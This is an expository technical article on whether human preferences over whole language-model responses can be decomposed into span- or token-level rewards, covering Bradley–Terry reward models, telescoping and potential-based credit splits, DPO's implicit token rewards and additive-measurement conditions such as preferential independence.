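# When can a preference over whole AI responses be decomposed into span-level rewards?

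## What does it mean to split a preference over a response into rewards for its parts?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgments of the text it produces. People pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, a second model learns from these choices to score responses, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that score higher. The judgments nearly always concern whole responses, but many training methods give each word or sentence its own reward and treat the sum as the quality of the response. Economists and mathematical psychologists have long studied when the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts, and their results bear directly on whether these summed rewards can accurately represent the original judgments.

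### From a judgment to a score

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the procedure into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons between responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model writes responses to a further set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the language model's parameters to make higher-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern in 2022, used about 33,000 prompts for the second step and 31,000 for the third. Developers often collect comparisons from a language model instead of people, giving it the prompt, two responses and instructions on how to judge them.

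Write x for the prompt and y for a response. The reward model assigns the pair a response-level reward r(x, y), a single number for the whole response. To connect these numbers with choices, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The log-odds of preferring y₁ to y₂ equal the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, y₁ has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. If y₁'s reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73 per cent, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88 per cent.

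The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that reads the internal state at the end of the response and outputs one number. Training lowers the loss −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over all the comparisons, where y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences, and shows that adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt does not change any predicted choice. The zero of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and a reward of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with the reward of another response to the same prompt.

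Anyone who uses the formula assumes that only the difference in rewards matters and that preferences are transitive, so that a response which beats a second one also tends to beat whatever the second one beats. Real judgments violate both assumptions, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes. These violations affect a reward model whether or not its score is split. Even if a reward r represents the judgments well enough, we still have to ask whether it can be written as a sum of rewards for the response's parts.

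The final step trains the model to maximise the average of r(x, y) over its own responses, minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) writes the penalty as β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where π is the model in training, π_ref is its starting point, KL is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets how strong the penalty is.

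### Why one score at the end makes learning slow

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. In reinforcement learning terms, the state at each step is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. A span is any contiguous piece of the response, from one token to a paragraph. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way of assigning reward, which it then proposes to change. Leaving aside the drift penalty, the model receives the response-level reward, r(x, y), at the final step and zero at every earlier step.

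If a 500-token response contains one false sentence and is otherwise fine, a low score pushes down the probability of all 500 tokens, including the good ones. Lambert explains that two widely used algorithms, GRPO and RLOO, compare a response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt, then apply the resulting "advantage" uniformly to every token. This still works on average, but it takes many samples. The false sentence turns up mostly in low-scoring responses, while the good sentences turn up in both high- and low-scoring ones, so the effects on the good sentences roughly cancel. An older algorithm, PPO, trains an additional network to predict the final reward from each unfinished response, so it can give different tokens different credit. The quality of those predictions remains in dispute, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of this "credit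 assignment" problem.

The problem gets worse as responses get longer. According to Zhang, a worked answer to a school mathematics problem takes about 500 tokens, and an answer to a hard competition problem takes 10,000 to 30,000 or more. When a model works through a task over many turns with tools, the total routinely reaches 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. If the model makes one wrong tool call at the third turn, dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty as the wrong call.

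*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) compares two kinds of feedback for a learner that has only a fixed set of n recorded trajectories, each a complete sequence of H steps. In one, every step has its own reward. In the other, each trajectory has a single number that on average equals the sum of its step rewards. With the single number, the guaranteed error is proportional to H²/√n, which is a factor of H worse than with step rewards. Ren and Xie proved that no algorithm can avoid this extra factor in the worst case. Because the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, making up for the factor takes H² times as much data, or a hundred times as much for ten steps. Their hard case has only two actions and deterministic transitions between steps, so the loss comes from combining H rewards into one number. Pairwise comparisons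 under the Bradley–Terry model give the same dependence on H.

Other theoretical work is less pessimistic about whole-trajectory feedback. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) concludes that such feedback is not inherently harder to learn from, statistically, than step-level feedback, provided that the data adequately cover the steps a good policy would take. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because that analysis ignores factors polynomial in H. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets the learner gather its own data and finds whole-trajectory rewards almost as good, to within a factor of about H, under a similar condition. That factor is large for a response of several hundred sentences. The paper also gives problems where whole-trajectory rewards are exponentially worse.

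Experimental evidence also comes from Wu and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 large, a small language model by present standards, to continue web text without becoming toxic. An automatic classifier rated toxicity from 0 to 1. One version of the model received a single reward after the whole continuation, and the other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the drop in toxicity that sentence caused. On test prompts, the worst of four continuations had an average toxicity of 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with the sentence rewards. Toxicity also fell faster during training with the sentence rewards. Because the sentence rewards add up to the single reward apart from a constant, both versions had the same goal, and the gain came from the timing of the rewards. The continuations were at most 48 tokens long, so the experiment doesn't show how large the gain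 would be at the lengths that Zhang describes. Denser rewards also take more computation, since the classifier has to run several times per response.

In a second task, long-form question answering, the same researchers asked annotators to mark which parts of an answer were irrelevant and which were false. They let annotators assign a third kind of error, missing information, only to the answer as a whole, because omitted information isn't in any span.

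The arguments for speed all depend on the value of the whole being a sum of rewards for steps. Ren and Xie also studied a case in which it is a product, so a trajectory is worth 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, much as one bad line ruins a proof. A learner given only whole-trajectory outcomes may then need on the order of 2^H trajectories, where H is the number of steps, or about a million for twenty steps. Rewards for parts would be especially useful here, but adding them up would misstate the goal.

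### Two senses of decomposition

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought summed rewards into deep reinforcement learning from preferences, before the method was applied to chatbots. The researchers showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. They assumed a hidden reward for each moment of a clip and made the probability of choosing a clip proportional to the exponential of its summed rewards. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a sum in place of r. In their terms, a reward function "generates" a person's preferences if the person prefers one clip to another whenever the first clip's total reward is higher.

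They also had to choose what each momentary reward could depend on, which they discussed in a footnote. In the basic version, it depends only on the current observation and action. For the Atari games, they let it depend on the preceding four observations, and they noted that it could in general depend on the whole sequence. Later work on language models mostly dropped the sum and treated a complete response as a single action. Span-level rewards bring back the sum, so we again have to choose what each reward can depend on.

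Cut a response y into consecutive spans s₁, s₂, …, sₙ. In the first sense of decomposition, each span has a stand-alone span reward uᵢ, which may depend on the prompt, the span and its position, but not on the other spans. With the prompt held fixed,

r(y) = Σᵢ uᵢ(sᵢ)

When the sum ranks responses as the preference does, the rewards uᵢ form an additive representation of that preference.

In the second sense, each span has a context-conditioned span reward, which may depend on the prompt and on all the text before the span:

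r(y) = Σᵢ r(sᵢ | x, s₁ … sᵢ₋₁)

Wu and colleagues' toxicity reward is of this second kind, because the same sentence can receive a different reward if the response opens differently.

The two formulas look alike, but they apply to different sets of preferences. A context-conditioned split always exists, because we can reward each span for the change it makes to a running score. A stand-alone split exists only if the preference has a rather special structure, which many reasonable preferences lack. The claim that a reward "decomposes over sentences" therefore conveys little unless we know which formula is meant.

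We also learn nothing just from the parts adding up to the right total. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) multiplies the response-level reward by non-negative sentence weights that sum to one, then divides each sentence's weight among its tokens in the same way. This is reward redistribution, which spreads a fixed reward over the spans, so the shares add up to the total for every response, even one whose sentences work only in combination. Redistribution may well help training, which is its purpose. It is a much stronger claim that a sentence has the same value whatever surrounds it, and people's choices can refute that claim.

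### An answer with three slots

For example, suppose a user asks which of two savings accounts, A or B, to open. The answer has three slots. The first recommends A or B. The second gives a reason that supports either A ("A charges no fees") or B ("B pays more interest"). The third may contain a closing warning that interest rates can change, or it may be empty. There are therefore eight possible answers.

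Suppose that the judge thinks A slightly the better account, and cares a good deal more that the reason should fit the recommendation. Without the warning, the response-level rewards might be these:

| | Reason supports A | Reason supports B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends A | 3 | 1 |
| Recommends B | 0 | 2 |

Suppose also that the warning adds 0.5 to any of the four. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the judge then picks the well-argued case for A over the well-argued case for B 73 per cent of the time, and an answer with the warning over the same answer without it 62 per cent of the time.

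The warning can have a stand-alone reward of 0.5 because it makes the same difference everywhere. The reason cannot have a stand-alone reward, because replacing the reason for A with the reason for B lowers the reward by 2 if the answer recommends A and raises it by 2 if the answer recommends B. This is called an interaction, meaning that the effect of changing one span depends on another span. If each reason had a fixed score, the reason for A would need a higher score than the reason for B to get the first row of the table right and a lower score to get the second row right. Adjusting the scores of the recommendations does not help, since the recommendation is the same within each row.

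A scorer whose input includes the preceding recommendation avoids this conflict because it can give the reason for A a high reward after "open A" and a low one after "open B".

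## Can any reward be split if each span is scored in the light of the text before it?

A scorer that reads the recommendation before scoring the reason can reproduce every reward in the savings-account table. The same approach works for any response-level reward and any way of splitting a response into spans. The proof takes one line and hardly constrains the individual span rewards, so most of the difficulty is in deciding what they mean.

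### Rewarding each span for the change it makes

Write h₀ for the prompt alone and hᵢ for the prompt followed by the first i spans. Choose any function V that gives a number to each of these prefixes, subject to two conditions: V(h₀) = 0, and V(hₙ) = r(y) once the response is complete. Then reward each span for the change it makes to V:

r(sᵢ | x, s₁ … sᵢ₋₁) = V(hᵢ) − V(hᵢ₋₁)

For a response of three spans, the total is

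[V(h₁) − V(h₀)] + [V(h₂) − V(h₁)] + [V(h₃) − V(h₂)] = V(h₃) − V(h₀) = r(y)

Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum.

The argument holds for any choice of V between the two ends. V could be the average reward of all responses that begin the same way, or the number of commas so far. Counting commas would give individual spans absurd rewards, but those rewards would still add up to exactly r(y).

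The condition V(h₀) = 0 is only a convenience. Without it, the total is r(y) − V(h₀). V(h₀) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out when two responses to that prompt are compared. *OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses this version for problems with a right answer. Its V is the probability that the model will reach the right answer from a given prefix, and the final reward is 1 or 0. If a model solves a problem 30 per cent of the time, the tokens of a correct solution share a total credit of 0.7, and those of an incorrect solution share −0.3. GRPO divides this total evenly among the tokens, while Li and colleagues want to give it to the tokens that changed the model's chances. *SAEPO* (2026) likewise defines a token's contribution as the change it produces in the probability of success.

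*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) assumes that any response-level reward splits into token rewards. The assumption is unnecessary because the paper's token rewards may depend on the preceding text, so the telescoping sum always provides such a split.

### Why text needs no independence condition

*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes text generation in the usual way, as a decision process where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Each new state is the old one with that token added, so the transition is deterministic.

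These states form a tree, because each prefix can be reached only from the prefix one token shorter. In a maze, by contrast, two routes can lead to the same square. Suppose a judge wants the walker to pick up a key before opening a door. A reward that depends only on the current square and the next move can't express this preference, because it gives opening the door the same score whether or not the walker picked up the key. A text prefix contains all the earlier text, so a reward that depends on the prefix can take any of it into account.

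Suppose a response has ten slots with ten options for each, which makes ten billion possible responses. Stand-alone span rewards give us only 100 numbers to reproduce the rewards of all ten billion. Context-conditioned rewards give us a separate number for every non-empty prefix, which is 11,111,111,110 numbers. We then have more numbers to choose than totals to match, and we can always find a solution, usually a great many.

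A token has no "context-free value by itself", according to *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026). The paper compares the expected reward after a token with the expected reward after the alternatives the model could have produced at the same point. The word "not" may therefore earn a large positive reward in one sentence and a large negative reward in another.

### The token rewards inside direct preference optimization

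Some models contain a split of this kind even though nobody trained them to score parts. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In the Bradley–Terry loss, it replaces r(x, y) with

β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where π, π_ref and β mean the same as in the drift penalty. A response scores well if the trained model is more likely to produce it than the starting model was. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm is a sum with one term per token:

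β log [π(yₜ | hₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | hₜ₋₁)]

The original derivation of DPO treated the whole response as one action and gave these terms no meaning of their own. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived the method again, one token at a time. They start with some token reward r(hₜ₋₁, yₜ), together with the drift penalty. Let V\*(h) be the best average total that a model can obtain from prefix h onwards, counting both rewards and penalties, with V\* = 0 for a finished response. Let Q\*(hₜ₋₁, yₜ) be the corresponding total once the model has chosen the token yₜ. The Bellman equation, which relates the value of one step to the value of the next, is then

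Q\*(hₜ₋₁, yₜ) = r(hₜ₋₁, yₜ) + β log π_ref(yₜ | hₜ₋₁) + V\*(hₜ)

Under this objective the best model, π\*, chooses each token with probability exp[(Q\*(hₜ₋₁, yₜ) − V\*(hₜ₋₁)) / β]. Taking logarithms gives β log π\*(yₜ | hₜ₋₁) = Q\*(hₜ₋₁, yₜ) − V\*(hₜ₋₁). If we substitute the Bellman equation for Q\* and move the π_ref term to the left, we get

β log [π\*(yₜ | hₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | hₜ₋₁)] = r(hₜ₋₁, yₜ) + V\*(hₜ) − V\*(hₜ₋₁)

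So DPO's token reward is the original token reward plus the change in V\*. Over a complete response the changes telescope, leaving the original total minus V\*(h₀), and V\*(h₀) cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that DPO can represent the preferences produced by any token-level reward. One step of their argument works backwards from the ends of responses to show that rewards and Q\* functions correspond one-to-one. This step relies on text forming a tree, in which no sequence of actions leads back to an earlier state.

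The theorem concerns only the total reward, so whether the individual terms identify the tokens a person would blame is an empirical question, and there is little evidence on it. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the offer from $38,000 to $250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. DPO's token rewards identified both errors and changed little elsewhere. The researchers show two more similar examples and call for a larger study.

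Other results are less encouraging. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which standard DPO fails to give distinctly high rewards to decisive words such as "descending order", though a modified version does. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked DPO's token rewards during a training run and found that the top fifth of tokens by reward at earlier checkpoints had only limited overlap with the top fifth at the end. We would expect more stability if the rewards reliably identified the words that decided people's choices.

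### Many splits fit the same preferences

The extra term V\*(hₜ) − V\*(hₜ₋₁) is an example of potential-based shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step doesn't change which policy is best, where Φ can be any function of the state and is called a potential. They also proved that no other addition is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless we know more about the environment. The result applies to mazes and robots as well as text. Potential-based shaping is usually used to give a learner hints, such as a bonus for moving closer to the goal, without teaching it to collect bonuses and never finish.

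Any two context-conditioned splits that give every text response the same total differ only by changes in a potential, Φ. At each prefix, Φ is the running total under the second split minus the running total under the first. It has a definite value there because each text prefix has only one history, and it is zero at the start and end of every response. The second split's reward for each span is therefore the first split's reward plus the change in Φ across that span. Conversely, adding the changes in any potential that is zero at both ends to a valid split gives another valid split.

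More comparisons between whole responses cannot settle which split is right. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that even unlimited comparisons of complete trajectories, made according to the Bradley–Terry model, determine the step rewards only up to potential-based shaping. The same is true even if the learner sees the exact total reward for every trajectory. Comparisons between fragments, including single steps, would remove this ambiguity.

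However, that solution assumes that people judge a fragment by the reward inside it. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) give reason to doubt this, using the example of two two-step paths in a task where every step has a reward of −1. The paths have the same total reward, but only one heads straight for the goal. People would presumably prefer that one, because they consider where a fragment leads. Earlier work by the same group found that a model based on departures from the best course of action fits human choices better than one based on reward within the fragment. But for complete responses to the same prompt, both models predict the same choices, because the intermediate values cancel.

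The ambiguity causes trouble when developers use a reward model on unfinished text. Some methods steer a language model as it generates, without changing its parameters, by adding the reward model's score for each possible next prefix to the log-probability of the token that would complete it. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a reward model trained only on complete responses can assign any value to a prefix. For example, it could give all of r(y) to the last token and zero reward to every other token. This would fit the comparisons perfectly but leave the language model unguided until the final token.

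Their remedy is to train the reward model on prefixes too, labeling prefixes of chosen responses "chosen" and prefixes of rejected responses "rejected". With enough data, the difference between two prefix scores gives the log-odds that a response starting with the first prefix beats one starting with the second. This removes the arbitrariness by choosing a particular V. The new scores are meaningful, but they measure how responses with a given prefix usually fare in the data, not the quality of the words already there.

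### How the credit depends on what might come next

Most methods that need a V use the expected final reward given the text so far. According to *RUDDER* (2018), a paper on delayed rewards, this is useful because a learner that can predict the final total earlier can also assign the reward earlier. Reinforcement-learning researchers call the differences between successive expectations "advantages", and several training methods use them as rewards for reasoning steps.

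A simpler version of the savings-account example shows what this choice does. It leaves out the warning, and the judge has no view about the accounts and cares only that the reason fits the recommendation. An answer is worth 1 if the reason fits and 0 if it clashes. The model chooses each recommendation and each reason with equal probability, whatever came before.

Before the answer starts, its expected reward is 0.5. It is still 0.5 after "open A" or "open B", because the reason that follows is equally likely to fit or to clash, so the recommendation gets a reward of 0. If the reason fits, the expected reward rises to 1 and the reason gets +0.5. If it clashes, the expected reward falls to 0 and the reason gets −0.5.

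If the model instead gives the reason first and the recommendation second, the judge's preferences and the four possible pairings stay the same. But the reason now gets 0 and the recommendation gets +0.5 or −0.5, so all the credit has moved from the reason to the recommendation.

No other choice of V can avoid this. The first span's reward cannot depend on a span that doesn't exist yet, so whatever depends on both spans must go into the second span's reward. A different V can add a bonus to the reward for "open A", but it must subtract the same amount from the rewards for both reasons that might follow, so the gap between the fitting reason and the clashing reason after "open A" is 1 under every V. Averaging over the two orders, as the Shapley value does, would give each span half the credit, but the model writes the answer in only one order.

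With more spans, the effect is gradual. Suppose a three-step proof is worth 1 if every step is correct and 0 otherwise, and the model gets each step right half the time. The chance of a correct proof is 0.125 at the start, and rises to 0.25, 0.5 and 1 after one, two and three correct steps. The steps therefore get rewards of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, although the proof needs all of them equally. A mistake gets a reward of −0.125 in the first step, but −0.5 in the third if the first two were correct.

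The split also depends on which continuations we assume. In the next table, we vary only the chance that the model follows its recommendation with a fitting reason. The judge's preferences stay the same, and the model always chooses between A and B with equal probability.

| Chance of a fitting reason | "Open A" | "Open B" | Fitting reason after A | Fitting reason after B | Clashing reason after A | Clashing reason after B |
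|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% after either | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 90% after A, 50% after B | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| 100% after either | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

In the second row, recommending A earns a positive reward and recommending B a negative one because the model is better at arguing for A, even though the judge is indifferent between the accounts. These rewards may be useful for training, since this particular model gives better answers when it recommends A, but the +0.2 doesn't mean that the judge prefers account A. The reward for the same words also shifts as training changes the model, and once the model always gives a fitting reason, that reason earns nothing.

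DPO's split depends on continuations in the same way, with one more adjustable number. A probability distribution over complete texts determines the probability of each next token uniquely, as *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle* (2022) proves. So once we fix the reward, the starting model and β, DPO has only one set of token rewards to converge to. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, worked out what they are. The sum of DPO's token rewards up to a given prefix equals

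β log E[exp(r(y) / β)]

where r(y) is DPO's own score for the whole response and the average runs over the ways in which the starting model might complete the prefix. This is a soft average that gives extra weight to the best completions. As β grows it approaches the ordinary mean, and as β shrinks towards zero it approaches the reward of the best possible completion.

In the savings example with even odds, a large β gives the familiar +0.5 for a fitting reason and −0.5 for a clashing one. With the same judge and starting model but β = 0.05, the value Yuan and colleagues used in their experiments, the fitting reason gets about +0.03 and the clashing one about −0.97. Yuan and colleagues see an advantage in an estimate that falls between the mean and the maximum. In their view, the mean underestimates a promising step when the model is too weak to finish the problem, and the maximum overestimates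 a step that succeeds only by luck.

We could also add up the credit in log-odds of success instead of probability. Li and colleagues show that the log-odds change at each token by log λ, where λ is how many times more likely that token is in attempts that succeed than in attempts that fail. These changes telescope as well. But a token can look important on one scale and negligible on the other. For example, a token that raises the log-odds by 0.1 raises the probability of success by about 0.025 when that probability is 50 per cent, but by less than 0.005 when it is already 95 per cent.

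### Training a reward model to score unfinished responses

The differences in V between successive prefixes telescope even when V is inaccurate. *TPPO* (2026) reports that value networks like PPO's fail to track how the value changes from one prefix to the next, and token-level credit consists of those changes.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) tries to get an accurate V from the reward model itself. An ordinary reward model produces a score at every token, but training uses only the last one. The paper's method, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling, also trains the model to make each earlier score equal the expected final score given the text so far. A token's credit is then the score at that token minus the score at the previous one.

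The method keeps the Bradley–Terry loss for the final score and adds two penalties for each response. Writing r(hₖ) for the score after k tokens and r(y) for the final score, they are

Lookahead: the sum over k of (r(hₖ) − r(y))²

Smoothness: the sum over k of (r(hₖ₋₁) − r(hₖ))²

In both penalties, the later score is a fixed target during training, so earlier scores are pulled towards later ones and not the reverse. The lookahead penalty works because the guess that minimises squared error is the average. For example, if responses with a certain beginning end up with scores of 0 and 4 equally often, the guess that minimises the penalty is 2. The smoothness penalty reaches the same result one step at a time, with each score predicting the next. Both correspond to standard ways of training value functions in reinforcement learning. The main experiments gave smoothness a weight of 0.1 and lookahead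 0.01, because heavier penalties made the final scores less accurate.

Nikulkov trained reward models of seven sizes and types on 90 per cent of a public set of about 80,000 comparisons, and tested them on the rest. The main test was whether the score halfway through each response already favoured the one that people or automated judges had chosen. Four of the seven models show the pattern:

| Starting model | Halfway accuracy, ordinary training | Halfway accuracy, coherent training | Final accuracy, ordinary training | Final accuracy, coherent training |
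|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3% | 57.6% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0% | 74.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% | 84.7% | 92.6% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1% | 88.9% | 93.5% | 93.6% |

Halfway through a response, ordinary reward models are only slightly more accurate than chance, as we would expect from Rashid and colleagues' theorem. The new training raised accuracy at that point from about 50 per cent to as much as 88.9 per cent, though the model that reached 88.9 started at 60.1, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little. Reward models with DPO's form reached 74 to 80 per cent halfway through, but their final accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points lower than that of ordinary reward models at every size.

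Nikulkov also plots the scores token by token. Asked for the first ten Fibonacci numbers, one response gives "0,1,1,2,3,5,10,13,21,34", with 10 in place of 8. The ordinary model's scores fluctuate across the whole response. The coherent model's score drops sharply at the 10, then partly recovers as correct numbers follow. It also drops when another response continues to an eleventh number.

A harder test is ProcessBench, a set of worked mathematical solutions in which the scorer must find the first wrong step. A coherent model trained on mathematics, with labels only for final answers, averaged 44.9 out of 100, compared with 43.2 for a similar DPO-style model. The best model trained with labels for individual steps scored 78.3. Changes in expected outcome therefore help locate errors, but much less than step labels do.

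Nikulkov found that the scores match true expectations only approximately. The prediction error shrinks as the response goes on, as it should, but it doesn't reach zero before the end. The end-of-response token often brings a large jump, because until then the response could still add something right or wrong. Early scores were too low for chosen responses and too high for rejected ones, but even a perfect predictor would show this pattern, since it couldn't tell from the opening words which response would win.

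The more informative test is whether the current score predicts the gap between it and the final score. If the current score were a true expectation of the final score, it would not predict the gap. Nikulkov found a positive correlation, with high scores tending to rise further by the end of the response and low scores tending to fall further. He concludes that the model does not use all the information in the prefix. But he ran this test separately on chosen and rejected responses, which brings in knowledge of the outcome, so the correlation is only a rough guide to the size of the error.

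Nikulkov notes that even exact expectations would describe "expected final outcome after continuation, not intrinsic prefix quality". The continuations come from the training data, and a language model's outputs soon differ from that data during training. This did little harm when he replaced PPO's separate value network with the coherent reward model. Using the reward model with its parameters frozen cut peak memory use by 27 per cent and the time per training step by 19 per cent, and the resulting language model earned similar scores from an independent reward model. But the score after "open A" in the savings-account answer would still depend on how well answers that recommend A tend to turn out in the training data.

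## What must a preference satisfy for each span to have a score of its own?

A stand-alone reward for "open A" would be the same regardless of what reason followed it or how well such answers usually turned out. This makes it easier to interpret than a context-conditioned reward, but for many preferences no such reward exists. Economists and mathematical psychologists worked out the conditions for one to exist in the 1960s. Gérard Debreu published a theorem in 1960, R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey took a different approach in 1964, and Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky collected the results in *Foundations of Measurement* in 1971.

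All of them assumed that we know which of two wholes a person prefers, but not by how much, and looked for scores for the parts whose sum gives the same ranking. Such scores can exist even when the parts interact. Suppose a response has two paragraphs, each with a quality mark from 1 to 3, and its reward is the product of the marks. The paragraphs interact, because raising the second mark from 1 to 3 adds 2 to the reward if the first mark is 1, and 6 if the first mark is 3. But the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and taking logarithms doesn't change the order of any two responses. If we score each paragraph by the logarithm of its mark, the sum ranks the responses correctly. An interaction rules out an additive representation only when no order-preserving rescaling of the reward can remove it.

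### Preferential independence

We write p ≿ q if the judge finds response p at least as good as response q, and p ~ q if the judge finds them equally good. If scores add up and two responses share a span, that span contributes the same amount to both totals, so it doesn't affect which response is better. Replacing it with another span, the same one in both responses, therefore can't change which is better. Gonzales's *Additive Utility Without Restricted Solvability on Every Components* defines independence this way. If the responses share several spans, we can replace them one at a time, so the ranking of the options for the remaining spans must be the same whatever the shared spans are. This property is called preferential independence, and an additive representation requires it for every group of spans.

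The savings-account answer fails this test. Recommending A is better when the answer gives the reason for A (3 against 0), but recommending B is better when it gives the reason for B (2 against 1). Rescaling can't fix this, because any rescaling that preserves order leaves both preferences unchanged.

A preference that treats a proof as worthless unless every step is correct also fails this requirement, though less severely. Suppose two two-step proofs have the same first step, but only one has a correct second step. If the first step is correct, the proof with the correct second step is better. If the first step is wrong, the proofs are equally worthless. A fixed score for the second step can't produce both a preference in the first case and a tie in the second.

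In the savings-account answer, only the recommendation and the reason fail to have scores of their own. The warning has one because it adds the same amount whichever recommendation and reason appear with it.

### Three or more spans

For responses with at least three spans, independence is nearly enough for each span to have its own score. The usual algebraic theorem has four conditions and assumes that at least three of the spans matter, meaning that changing any one of them sometimes changes how much the judge likes the response.

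- **Weak order.** The judge can compare any two responses, and the comparisons are transitive.
- **Restricted solvability.** Suppose that one option for a span makes a response worse than some target response, and another option makes it better. Then some option for that span makes the two exactly equal.
- **The Archimedean condition.** If we keep improving one span by steps of equal size, we eventually outweigh any fixed difference elsewhere, unless we run out of options first.
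- **Preferential independence** of every group of spans.

Under these conditions, an additive representation exists. Debreu's version replaces solvability and the Archimedean condition with continuity, which means that small changes in a response never cause jumps in preference. Wakker, in *Additive Representation for Equally Spaced Structures* (1991), describes independence as the main condition in Debreu's result. He had earlier argued, in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (1988), that the algebraic version is preferable.

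A judge who puts safety before everything else can violate the Archimedean condition, because no number of stylistic improvements can make up for even a small loss of safety. If safety and style both vary continuously, no real-valued score can represent this ranking. With only finitely many options, we can still represent it by spacing the safety scores far enough apart that style never outweighs a difference in safety.

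The theorem also tells us how much freedom the scores have. If u₁, …, uₙ and v₁, …, vₙ both represent the same ranking, then

vᵢ = α · uᵢ + βᵢ

where α is positive and the same for every span, while each span has its own constant βᵢ. We can therefore meaningfully claim that improving the opening in a certain way is worth twice as much as improving the ending in a certain way. We can't claim that the opening contributed 40 per cent of a response's score, since adding 5 to every possible opening and subtracting 5 from every possible ending leaves the totals unchanged. This is still far less freedom than context-conditioned rewards have. They allow a change in any potential, whereas these constants depend only on the span's position.

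To see why independence does so much, suppose we try to build the scores from comparisons alone. Call the three spans a, b and c, and start from a response (a₀, b₀, c₀). Choose a better option a₁ for the first span and call the improvement one unit. Then find options for the other two spans that are worth just as much:

(a₁, b₀, c₀) ~ (a₀, b₁, c₀) ~ (a₀, b₀, c₁)

Next, find options a₂ and b₂ that are each worth two units, by matching them against a₁ and b₁ together:

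(a₂, b₀, c₀) ~ (a₁, b₁, c₀) ~ (a₀, b₂, c₀)

If scores add up, a₂ with b₁ is worth three units, and so is a₁ with b₂. The two combinations must therefore tie. We didn't choose the options to make this happen, but we can prove it by using the third span as a yardstick:

1. Since (a₀, b₁, c₀) ~ (a₀, b₀, c₁), we can replace the shared a₀ with a₁ and get (a₁, b₁, c₀) ~ (a₁, b₀, c₁). The left side ties with (a₂, b₀, c₀), so (a₂, b₀, c₀) ~ (a₁, b₀, c₁). Replacing the shared b₀ with b₁ gives (a₂, b₁, c₀) ~ (a₁, b₁, c₁).
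2. Since (a₁, b₀, c₀) ~ (a₀, b₀, c₁), we can replace b₀ with b₁ and get (a₁, b₁, c₀) ~ (a₀, b₁, c₁). The left side ties with (a₀, b₂, c₀), so (a₀, b₂, c₀) ~ (a₀, b₁, c₁). Replacing a₀ with a₁ gives (a₁, b₂, c₀) ~ (a₁, b₁, c₁).

Both combinations tie with (a₁, b₁, c₁), so they tie with each other. The full proof extends this argument to larger totals and smaller units. The Archimedean condition ensures that a finite number of units reaches every option, and that number becomes the option's score.

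A third span can serve as a yardstick for the other two only if it has enough options. In *Additive Utility Without Solvability on All Components*, Gonzales constructs a preference in which two parts vary continuously and a third has just two options. The preference satisfies independence, yet adding up separate scores can't represent it, even for the first two parts.

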